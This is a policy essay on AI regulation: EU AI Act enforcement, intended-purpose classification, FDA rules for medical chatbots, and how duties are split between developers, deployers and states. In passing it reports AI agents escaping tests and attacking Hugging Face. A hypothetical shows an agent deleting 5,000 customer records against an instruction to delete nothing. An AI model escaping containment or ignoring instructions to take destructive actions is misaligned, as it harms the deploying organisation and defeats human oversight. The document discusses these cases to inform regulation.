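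*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their escaped agents and later asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg expects formal investigations, but they might not open until January.

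Even so, the AI Office knew whom to ask, unlike New York City's department. It is also easy to see which large developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, that X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta had not signed. Meta broke no law by not signing, but the AI Office must find out some other way how it complies. Nobody could draw up a similar list of employers in New York City, because nobody knows which of them use hiring tools.

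### Few companies, scarce experts

Even a small number of developers can be hard to check. An official with no training can see whether an employer has posted an audit, but the AI Office needs staff who could run the tests themselves to judge whether a developer has tested its model properly. If a developer reports that its model failed to break into a practice network in 50 attempts, an official who can't repeat the test with better tools has to trust the report.

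In July the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission wants 38 more people for enforcement. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the office as already expanding by that number, but Soares notes that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

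A report cited by Lawfare recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, more than twice the combined size of the two teams. The report is by Pour Demain, which campaigns for full enforcement of the Act.

Funding and pay are part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million Britain's AI Security Institute started with, although the British institute has no AI Act to enforce. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute within a year. The office can also get advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, but the panel doesn't replace staff who can spend months on one company.

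CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that, under the 2026 amendments, the office also has sole oversight of AI systems whose developer built the underlying model. This is sensible because it avoids dividing responsibility for a product like ChatGPT between one regulator for the model and 27 for the chatbot. But the same office must now deal with both chatbots that don't identify themselves as AI and agents that escape from tests.

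Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its new powers actively, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A regulator of 20,000 employers would struggle to focus in the same way, because it would first have to find out which of them used AI in the most dangerous ways.

Even the best-known developers can hide things. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, including how much computation a developer used and how its models performed in tests. The AI Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These could be more useful than New York City's complaint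 line, because a developer's engineers know what happened in a test, whereas a rejected applicant usually doesn't know a tool was involved.

Governments can also leave some of the checking to private experts. Two of the bills in Congress would have independent organisations verify frontier models, and New York City already relies on private auditors. But the 17 potential violations that the Comptroller's staff found included problems with the audits' quality and the auditors' independence. The city department had missed most of these problems and had made little use of the specialists in the city's technology office. A regulator that uses private auditors can employ fewer experts, but it still needs some who can recognise a bad audit.

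## Systems with no fixed purpose

Before auditing an AI product, an auditor has to know which rules apply to it. Under many product laws, that depends on the product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker states for it. A company that sells plastic tubing for aquariums has few legal duties. If it sells the same tubing for feeding hospital patients, it is selling a medical device and must satisfy a health regulator.

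Regulating a product by its stated purpose works well when the product has one main use, because the maker knows the main risks and can test for them. The maker also doesn't have to answer for every odd thing a customer does. But a general chatbot has no main use, so its legal purpose depends almost entirely on how the company describes it. If the company presents it as an assistant for everything, its purpose includes lending, hiring and medicine. If the company's terms exclude those uses, the same chatbot's legal purpose leaves out things that customers do with it every day.

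### How the EU ran out of categories

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few practices, put heavy duties on listed "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most other systems, such as spam filters, alone. A general chatbot could score a borrower or write a poem, but its maker didn't intend it for either use in particular, so the draft would have required little of it beyond telling people they were talking to a machine.

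On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments of the member states agreed that general-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use should meet some of the high-risk requirements. A maker would be exempt if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. The exclusion would not count if the maker had good reason to expect misuse, and a maker that learned of misuse would have to act against it.

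In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed duties on the developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that other products build on, regardless of how the models were used. The final compromise was closer to Parliament's approach. It created what Meyers and colleagues call a "parallel regime" for general-purpose models, with documentation duties for most developers and heavier duties for those whose models carry systemic risk.

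The new layer gave developers duties that don't depend on a purpose, but those duties concern the model. The Act still classifies the chatbot built on the model by its purpose, so the original problem remains for the product people use.

The European Commission has since tried to solve this problem by interpretation. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a company as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The whole system then counts as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or advertising promote it. This is stricter than Colorado's exemption for chatbots, which requires a use policy but doesn't depend on whether anyone enforces it.

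If a chatbot's terms forbid using it for hiring decisions but its maker's website shows a recruiter ranking CVs with it, the chatbot would probably be high-risk under the draft guidelines. If the maker deleted that page and repeated the exclusion in all its materials, the chatbot probably would not be high-risk, even if just as many recruiters kept using it. The guidelines might therefore not cover a company that consistently forbids a use but does nothing when customers ignore the ban. The governments' 2022 proposal dealt with such companies better. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

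### When the bank becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act can move a developer's responsibilities to another organisation if the developer has properly excluded a use. An organisation takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. It also takes them on if it puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies one.

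Suppose the Denver loan officer works in Lyon, and his bank uses a general chatbot to assess borrowers although the developer has excluded lending. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank would have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, show that it is accurate enough and assess whether it conforms to the Act. This puts the duty on the party that chose the use. The bank knows its borrowers and lending rules but very little about the model.

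Article 25 requires the original developer to give the new provider information and technical access, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank, which has its new duties because of this exclusion, therefore has no right to the help it needs to carry them out.

That may be a reasonable result for a careful bank, which would conclude that it can't comply and buy a product made for lending. It is less useful against a loan officer who pastes in one application without telling anybody. He may not even have changed the system's intended purpose, because the Act defines that purpose by the provider's documents and statements, which he hasn't altered. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

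### When a modified model counts as new

A company can also alter the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it on its own examples. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this case. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, an indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

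Few modifiers will come close to this threshold. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third of the training compute would be almost 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and fine-tuning typically takes less than a thirtieth of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation uses a third of a fixed number instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this number as 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for the rest. Oddly, a modifier who knows that a model was trained with 10^26 operations can use ten times as much computation before becoming a provider as one who doesn't.

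The high threshold spares thousands of small firms that adapt a model to answer customers' questions about products such as washing machines. But it measures only how much computation a modification uses, and a small modification can make a model much more dangerous. For example, removing the safety filters from a powerful open model might well increase its risk, yet use far less computation than the one-third threshold.

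A stated purpose can bring some modifiers under the rules on systems when they have used too little computation for the rules on models to apply. A company that fine-tunes a model to decide which emergency patients a hospital sees first has built a high-risk system, however little computation it used. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards and publishes the result with no stated purpose is much harder to place, because they have also used too little computation for the rules on models and have named no use for the rules on systems to cover.

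### Sony's video recorder

American copyright law dealt with a machine with many uses long before chatbots. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 because people were using its Betamax video recorder to tape films from television. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller responsible for customers' infringements if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch them later, which the Court considered fair use.

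This test depends on what the machine can do and what people do with it, so Sony's case didn't rest on a disclaimer. The test also kept a useful product on sale. Film studios later made a lot of money from video cassettes, which they might not have made if they had won the case. Betamax is probably the best precedent for leaving the makers of general tools alone and holding users to the ordinary law.

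The Sony ruling is a weaker precedent for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers. The Court noted that Sony had contact with users of its recorders only at the moment of sale, whereas a chatbot's developer handles every request and can quickly change the product for everybody. Open-weight models are much more like the video recorder in this respect. The studios were also complaining about lost income, which a court can order somebody to repay, so it was sensible to wait and see how people used the recorder. Waiting is much less sensible when the possible harm is a missed cancer.

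The Court limited the protection in 2005, in a case against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. It held that a company that promotes its product for infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product has lawful uses. The Commission's draft guidelines use a similar idea, under which a company's advertising matters as well as its terms. Promotion is good evidence of what a company wants, but a chatbot company rarely needs to advertise a risky use, because customers discover it by typing a question.

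### What doctors may do with a drug

Medicine has a more developed way of handling uses that a maker didn't state. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, which the company lists on its label. Doctors may use their professional judgment to prescribe it for something else, a practice known as off-label prescribing, but the company generally may not promote that use.

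Doctors need the freedom to prescribe drugs for unlisted uses. A drug approved for adults may be the best treatment for a sick child, and the company may never run a separate trial because too few children have the disease. If the FDA banned every unlisted use, such patients could not get the drug.

Several safeguards make off-label prescribing tolerable. The doctor has years of training and a licence that a state board can take away. A patient harmed by a careless prescription can sue. The prescription leaves a record, a pharmacist can question it, and researchers can later compare what happened to patients who took the drug for different reasons. The drug has also passed tests for at least one use, so doctors know something about safe doses and side effects. These safeguards give people a reason to take care and a way to notice mistakes, though they don't guarantee that an off-label prescription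 is wise.

A doctor who consults a general chatbot still has her licence, her liability and the patient's file, and she can use her medical knowledge to reject bad advice. Comparing the chatbot to a drug is therefore reasonable, although she has less to start from because the chatbot may not have been tested for any medical use.

Attaching safety rules to decisions fails for a patient who asks the chatbot directly. He has no training, and there is no pharmacist to question the answer. If he follows bad advice, the only company he could sue is one whose terms told him not to rely on it. The records are better than a pharmacy's in one way, since the developer may have the whole conversation. But the developer usually doesn't know what happened to him next, and the hospital that treats him may never learn what the chatbot told him, so there may be no one who can connect the advice with the injury.

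Patients with the fewest alternatives may be the most exposed to bad medical advice from chatbots. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, a study of chatbots' medical answers, cites a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. These people may otherwise get no advice at all, which is a reason to improve chatbots' answers and not only to discourage people from asking.

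### A chatbot under the FDA's rules

American law makes software a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other medical purposes. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

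- **No images or signals.** It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- **Medical information.** It must work from material such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
- **A professional user.** It must give recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- **Reasons the user can check.** The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation and not rely mainly on the software.

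These conditions resemble the rules for off-label drugs, because both relax control over the product when a qualified person decides how to use it for each patient. The last condition also excludes software for urgent decisions, on the grounds that a doctor in a hurry can't check its reasoning. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind their software so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients.

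Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers gets no such exclusion. Under the guidance, it meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules against products it considers low-risk. The guidance also treats an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

| Product | Who receives the advice | Probable status |
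|---|---|---|
| Software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms and test results, with reasons | A doctor | Not a device, if it meets all four conditions |
| The same software, if it also reads the X-ray | A doctor | A device |
| An app sold to identify skin diseases from photographs | A patient | A device |
| A general chatbot whose maker says it isn't for diagnosis | A patient | Disputed |

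The last two products might give the same person the same answer about the same photograph of a mole, but their legal positions differ because their makers intended, or said they intended, different uses.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their medical records and ask about test results or a coming appointment. OpenAI describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care", and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is a medical device. The FDA can infer a maker's intention from any relevant source, including a product's design, how it is distributed and what the maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about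 their health. Martin and Peile therefore treat the lack of safeguards against diagnosis as part of the product's design and evidence of its purpose.

The argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT Health, which is hard to call a general product because it is named for health and reads medical records. It is weaker for the ordinary chatbot, because knowing about a use isn't always enough to prove intention. If it were, drug and device companies would be held to intend every off-label use they learned of. Under the FDA's regulations, the maker of an authorised device doesn't intend a new use merely because it knows that health-care providers use the device that way. That protection doesn't mention patients, or products that the FDA has never authorised, so it leaves the position of a general chatbot open.

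Relying on design would also encourage developers to refuse all medical questions, including whether chest pain needs an ambulance, because refusing would be the safest legal course.

For now, the FDA seems unlikely to bring such a case. In January its commissioner, Marty Makary, said of products that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google", that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables decision support tools*). He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. Makary has since left. In July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, clarified that certain policies Makary had set out in medical journals were not official (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). Makary's television remark has no more legal force than a journal article, but the FDA has not announced a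 different policy on general chatbots.

### The penalty for having a narrow purpose

The FDA does review chatbots whose makers state a medical purpose. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the small company UpDoc announced in June that the FDA had cleared what it calls the first medical-device software to use language models that talk to patients. The permitted use is narrow. IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device* explains that the software is available only by prescription to people with type 2 diabetes, and that a physician sets the dosing instructions.

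Without a prescription, a patient could ask a general chatbot about her dose and get an answer from a product that no regulator has reviewed for that purpose. The company that described its product precisely, limited what it could do and involved a physician had to go through the FDA, while the company whose chatbot gives advice on nearly everything did not. A test of intended purpose can therefore put the heaviest duties on the product that is easiest to check, and it gives start-ups a reason to describe their medical products as general ones.

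In an August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked whether it should evaluate such products more like medical boards evaluate doctors. According to Lenz's summary in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), a product would first take standard tests of its knowledge and safety. It might then work on real patients' cases without affecting their care, or talk to people trained to act as patients. The strictness of the evaluation would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Monitoring would continue after release.

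This idea is promising because it would replace some of what a patient loses when no licensed person reads the chatbot's answer. A drug has a fixed list of uses to test, but a doctor, like a chatbot, must handle whatever problems patients bring. Medicine already uses exams and supervised practice to judge people whose future cases nobody can list.

But the FDA would still evaluate each product by its intended use. A general chatbot with a disclaimer would not have to take the exam. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI, but it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. American states, not the FDA, license doctors, and some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work (Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

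Comments to the FDA closed on 19 October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the makers of these devices to be responsible for their safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports sorting products by how independently they operate and how much harm they could cause. It also insists that "device" should not cover tools outside the statutory definition, which would leave the regulatory position of a general chatbot unchanged. The Chamber's members include developers of such models. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments and still has to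 develop its policy.

Lawmakers could avoid the question of intention by basing a developer's duties on how people actually use its system. A developer that hosts a chatbot can estimate this by sampling conversations. If 400 of 10,000 sampled conversations were about symptoms, about 4% of its traffic would be medical, or two million conversations a week on a service with 50 million. Above a set number of medical conversations, a law could require the developer to test the chatbot's answers to common medical complaints, direct emergencies to an ambulance and collect reports of injuries, whatever its terms of use say. The developer could still sell the chatbot without getting approval for every medical use.

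This trigger has its own problems. Somebody would have to classify private conversations about people's health, though software could do most of this without a person reading them. The law would have to require the count, because otherwise developers would be safer not knowing. The trigger also would not work for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people ask a model they run on their own computers.

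### What sector law misses

People who oppose special rules for AI reply that chatbots don't need a purpose of their own, because existing laws already cover each use. Wang and colleagues make this point carefully, arguing that different uses raise different worries. A banking regulator knows what an unfair refusal looks like and a health regulator knows what harm a missed diagnosis can do, while an office in charge of "AI" may lack both kinds of knowledge.

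Whether a sector's law covers the use of a general-purpose chatbot depends on what triggers that law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to what a lender does, so it covers a loan officer who uses a chatbot, whatever the chatbot was built for. Medical-device law depends on what the maker intends the product to do, so it may not cover a chatbot that does the same thing as a medical device. The difference is largest when consumers use the product directly. Sector law binds the loan officer, a professional who chose to use the chatbot. When a patient uses one at home, no professional is involved, and nobody wants to regulate the patient.

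Sector law can fall short even where its triggers work, because some harms, Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product*, come from many products together rather than from any one of them. He compares these harms to the claim that smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health. If that claim is true, no single phone or app did the damage, so a regulator that judged each release separately could have approved them all. He expects the same problem with AI therapists, companions and advisers, whose effects depend on how widely they are used. He also thinks autonomous agents will make it harder to separate the maker who designs a tool from the user who chooses what to do with it.

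Leicht concludes that policy should concentrate on inputs, such as the companies that build models and who controls computing power, and should tolerate some preventable harm from particular uses. Leicht's diagnosis is better than this remedy. A law on companies that spent heavily on developing smartphones would not, by itself, have revealed that teenagers were sleeping badly. Noticing such a harm requires studying the people who use the products, and reducing it probably requires rules about particular uses, such as how an app treats children. Similarly, a developer's good plan for protecting its model's weights would do little for a patient harmed by the model's bad advice.

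His argument is stronger for a single flaw that appears in many sectors at once. Suppose an update makes a popular chatbot too ready to agree with people. It tells one user that a lump is harmless, another that a contract is safe to sign, and a third that she can stop taking her medicine. If the flaw causes 100 serious injuries or losses in a year, spread evenly over 20 fields, each field's regulator would hear of fewer than five. That few would look like bad luck, and only someone who could see all 100 would suspect the update.

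The developer is the obvious party to look for faults in a general-purpose model, but the law often doesn't require it to. Meyers and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release. These developers and the companies that build products on their models also don't have to tell each other about serious incidents. Meyers and colleagues propose a shared system for reporting incidents across sectors, with standard forms and protection for trade secrets. Medical and financial regulators could then discover that they were dealing with the same fault. But someone would still need the power to make the developer fix it, and a health regulator's power over a general chatbot may depend on the chatbot having a medical purpose, which the developer has disclaimed.

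## Dividing duties between makers and users

When a patient follows bad advice from a chatbot, a hospital may see the injury, but only the developer can fix the model. Lawmakers can regulate both makers and users. The United States did this with cars, putting duties on manufacturers as well after decades of concentrating on drivers.

### Drivers and cars

Until the 1960s, American road-safety policy focused mostly on drivers. States licensed them, police fined them, and public campaigns promoted careful driving. This made some sense because most crashes involve a driver's mistake, but the car's design often determines whether the mistake kills anyone. In a head-on crash, a rigid steering column could crush the chest of a driver who would otherwise have survived, and only the manufacturer could change the column.

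The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 allowed the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. Early standards required seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. William Haddon, the doctor who first ran the federal programme, asked what the people, the vehicle and the surroundings each contributed before, during and after a crash. A drunk driver may cause a crash, for example, but a stronger door latch may keep his passenger inside the car. It can therefore make sense to put a duty on someone who is not to blame for the accident.

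Seat belts show how much a duty on the maker can depend on a duty on the user. Suppose wearing a belt saves half of the people who would otherwise die in a crash. Then belts save seven of every 100 such people if 14 wear them, and 45 if 90 do. Regulators tried to increase belt use through the car alone, and most 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Owners hated this, and Congress abolished the requirement within the year. States later required people to wear belts, starting with New York in 1984, and many more people did.

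In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the federal car safety standards had saved no lives overall. He used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the standards, and about that many had died with them. He thought drivers who felt safer took more risks, so fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died. Later studies mostly found that riskier driving had a much smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham concluded in the 1980s that the standards had prevented far more deaths than riskier driving had caused. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that compulsory seat-belt laws reduced deaths inside cars with no significant increase in deaths among other road users.

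Peltzman's worry that safety rules make people less careful may be more serious for AI. A driver who relies too much on his seat belt still risks his own life, but a loan officer who reads files less carefully because the developer has tested the chatbot for bias puts only the applicants at risk.

### Four tests for placing a duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained that the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make that party careful, because the party may be unable to pay for the harm or may never be sued. He also asked who knows most about the risk. These arguments suggest four tests: who can reduce the risk most cheaply, who has the necessary information, whom a court can find and make pay, and whether anyone can undo the harm.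 The last test mainly affects when a duty should apply, since a duty to prevent harm that nobody can undo has to apply beforehand.

| Harm | Who can reduce the risk most cheaply | Who has the information | Whom a court can find and make pay | Can anyone undo the harm? | Where the main duty belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased loan refusal | The bank for its own decisions, the developer for a bias in the model | The bank has the file, the developer has the test results | Both | Largely, if the bank reconsiders soon | The bank, with a duty on the developer to share what it knows |
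| Help with a biological weapon | The developer and companies that make DNA to order | The developer, if it hosts the model | The developer, though it could not pay for an epidemic | No | The developer before release, and DNA companies before each sale |
| A flawed medical answer to a patient at home | The developer | The developer has the conversation, the hospital sees the injury | The developer | Sometimes | The developer, with reports from hospitals |
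| An agent that acts against instructions | The developer for its training, the deployer for what it can access | The developer knows its habits, the deployer knows what it is connected to | Usually both | Sometimes | Both, for different tasks |

Different parties may be able to address different parts of the same harm at the lowest cost. If 1,000 banks each spent $20,000 testing the same model for bias, the total would be $20 million. The developer might run the same tests once for $500,000. But the developer could not cheaply check where each bank sets its cutoff or whether loan officers read the rest of the file, so the banks would still have to check those things themselves.

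The tests can also conflict. An attacker can prevent a biological attack most easily, by not carrying it out, and he knows more about the plan than anyone. But he fails the third test, because a court will probably not find him in time and he could never pay for the damage. For medical advice, the division of responsibility changes if a doctor asks the question. As with off-label prescribing, she can use her training to reject a bad suggestion, so she should share the responsibility.

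Duties are hardest to divide when the AI is an agent. Suppose a company connects an agent to its customer records and tells it to delete nothing, but the agent deletes 5,000 records to free up space. The developer might have needed months of research to make the agent more obedient, while the company could have prevented the loss in a few minutes by giving the agent read-only access, so the duty seems to fall on the company. But the company may not have known that the agent sometimes ignores instructions. If the developer knew and didn't tell the company, the developer should bear much of the blame.

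### What each side must tell the other

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares two traditions that could supply this information. "Upstream" safety work examines what a model can do, such as helping with a weapon or escaping human control. "Downstream" work is traditional safety engineering, which examines a product where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must limit the force with which it touches frail people, while the same robot in a factory must let maintenance staff switch off its autonomous functions before they start work.

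Downstream engineers work backwards from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, to the faults that could cause it. They also work forwards from a part's known faults to the effects each could have. Both methods require knowledge of how the part fails. A developer's tests may supply some of this, but usually in general terms, such as that a model does worse in conditions unlike its training data. Somebody then has to work out what that means in a particular setting. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, McDermid and colleagues ask whether the road signs differ, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance. They admit that nobody has yet developed a full method for doing this with general-purpose models.

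Their experience also suggests why the developer can't do all this work alone. Car engineers sometimes analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One member of the team advised on a flat electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing one real design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

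Makers and users can detect some dangers only by sharing what they know. Imagine that a hospital puts three automatic checks on a chatbot's answers, and each misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But if all three run on the same underlying model, they may share a blind spot. If that blind spot covers one dangerous answer in 1,000, at least one in 1,000 will get through, at least 1,000 times as many as the hospital expected. Engineers call this a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models trained on the same data probably share limitations. The hospital can't discover the problem unless its suppliers say which models they use.

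For a shipping company that uses a general-purpose model to plan voyages, the necessary exchange might look like this:

| Information | Who has it | What the other side can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Known ways the model goes wrong | Developer | Work out which of them could endanger a ship |
| What the developer tested and what it left out | Developer | Run the missing tests |
| What an update has changed | Developer | Test again before the next voyage |
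| What the model does on board, and how bad a mistake could be | Shipping company | Test for the mistakes that matter most |
| Errors and near misses at sea | Shipping company | Find out whether other customers have the same problem |
| Changes to the model or its safeguards | Shipping company | Say whether earlier test results still apply |

Current law requires developers to help users only in some cases. In Colorado, developers must provide documentation for a tool only if they offered it for the purpose it is used for. Under the EU's AI Act, a bank can be left without help from a developer that excluded lending from the tool's intended uses.

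McDermid and colleagues suggest a similar exchange between regulators. A maritime agency understands ships but has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. A national AI regulator could advise it about models and watch for failures that affect many sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. The maritime agency would report any problem that seemed to extend beyond shipping. This would help reveal a flaw that causes only a few injuries in each sector.

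### Washington and the states

The 1966 Act on vehicle safety also divided work between the federal government and the states. The federal government sets standards for cars, while states license drivers and write traffic laws. A state can't set its own standard for something a federal vehicle standard already covers, but people can still bring many ordinary lawsuits against a manufacturer that has met the federal standard. Several 2026 proposals would divide AI regulation in roughly the same way. The federal government would regulate frontier models, and states would continue to regulate most uses.

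OpenAI published one such proposal on 2 June, which Khan (2026) reviews provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would build a federal law from the common elements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and then override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on other subjects, such as protecting young people. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block their release, and developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

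Khan warns that Congress can override state laws in a day, while the tests and qualified auditors that the federal system needs may take years to develop. Khan also expects long court battles over what counts as "the same" risks, and points out that OpenAI leaves discrimination, privacy and fraud out of its definition of safety without specifying which law should cover them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in answering to one government instead of 50, but the idea also has a practical basis. A developer can't easily train a different model for every state, whereas a bank that lends in several states already has to follow different rules in each.

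Two days after OpenAI's proposal, Republican representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it.

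On 23 July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. This ban would have no three-year limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors were aiming at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how organisations use AI, protect minors, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

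Under that text, Colorado could keep its rules for the bank that refused a loan, and the federal government would handle AI help with biological weapons. The medical answer would fall between them. One clause barred states from requiring developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" to a government body. Read literally, that would stop a state from requiring a chatbot's developer to report injuries to adult patients. But the bill's federal reporting duty covered only "critical" incidents, such as stolen weights, loss of control or catastrophic harm. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its heading mentions frontier AI, but the U.S. House text doesn't clearly limit it to frontier models.

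The bill also had the timing problem that Khan described. Large developers would have had up to a year after enactment to publish their first federal risk plans, but the ban on state duties had no such delay. If the ban displaced SB 53 immediately, California could lose the power to enforce its own plan requirement before any federal plan was due. It was unclear whether the ban would affect SB 53, because the bill barred only "new" duties and didn't specify whether duties already in force counted as new.

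Congress has made little progress since then. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containment after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December the sponsors had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, which the Senate's draft would have done. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

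The revised approach is safer while the federal system is not yet operating. Developers would have to follow more than one set of rules, but California could keep enforcing SB 53 until the federal government had shown that it could do the job. Congress could override state laws once federal evaluators had examined some models.

### An old law and a software supplier

Courts may also put duties on a maker under laws that don't mention AI. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software helps employers screen job applicants. He claims its recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that he does not claim Workday was his employer, which would normally be a serious obstacle in an employment case.

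The federal court in California let the case continue because American discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the judge found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the court wanted to avoid a loophole in liability. Otherwise, an employer could blame the software for a rejection, and the supplier could reply that it was not the employer. SCHUFA and the German lender had similarly tried to divide responsibility for a refused loan.

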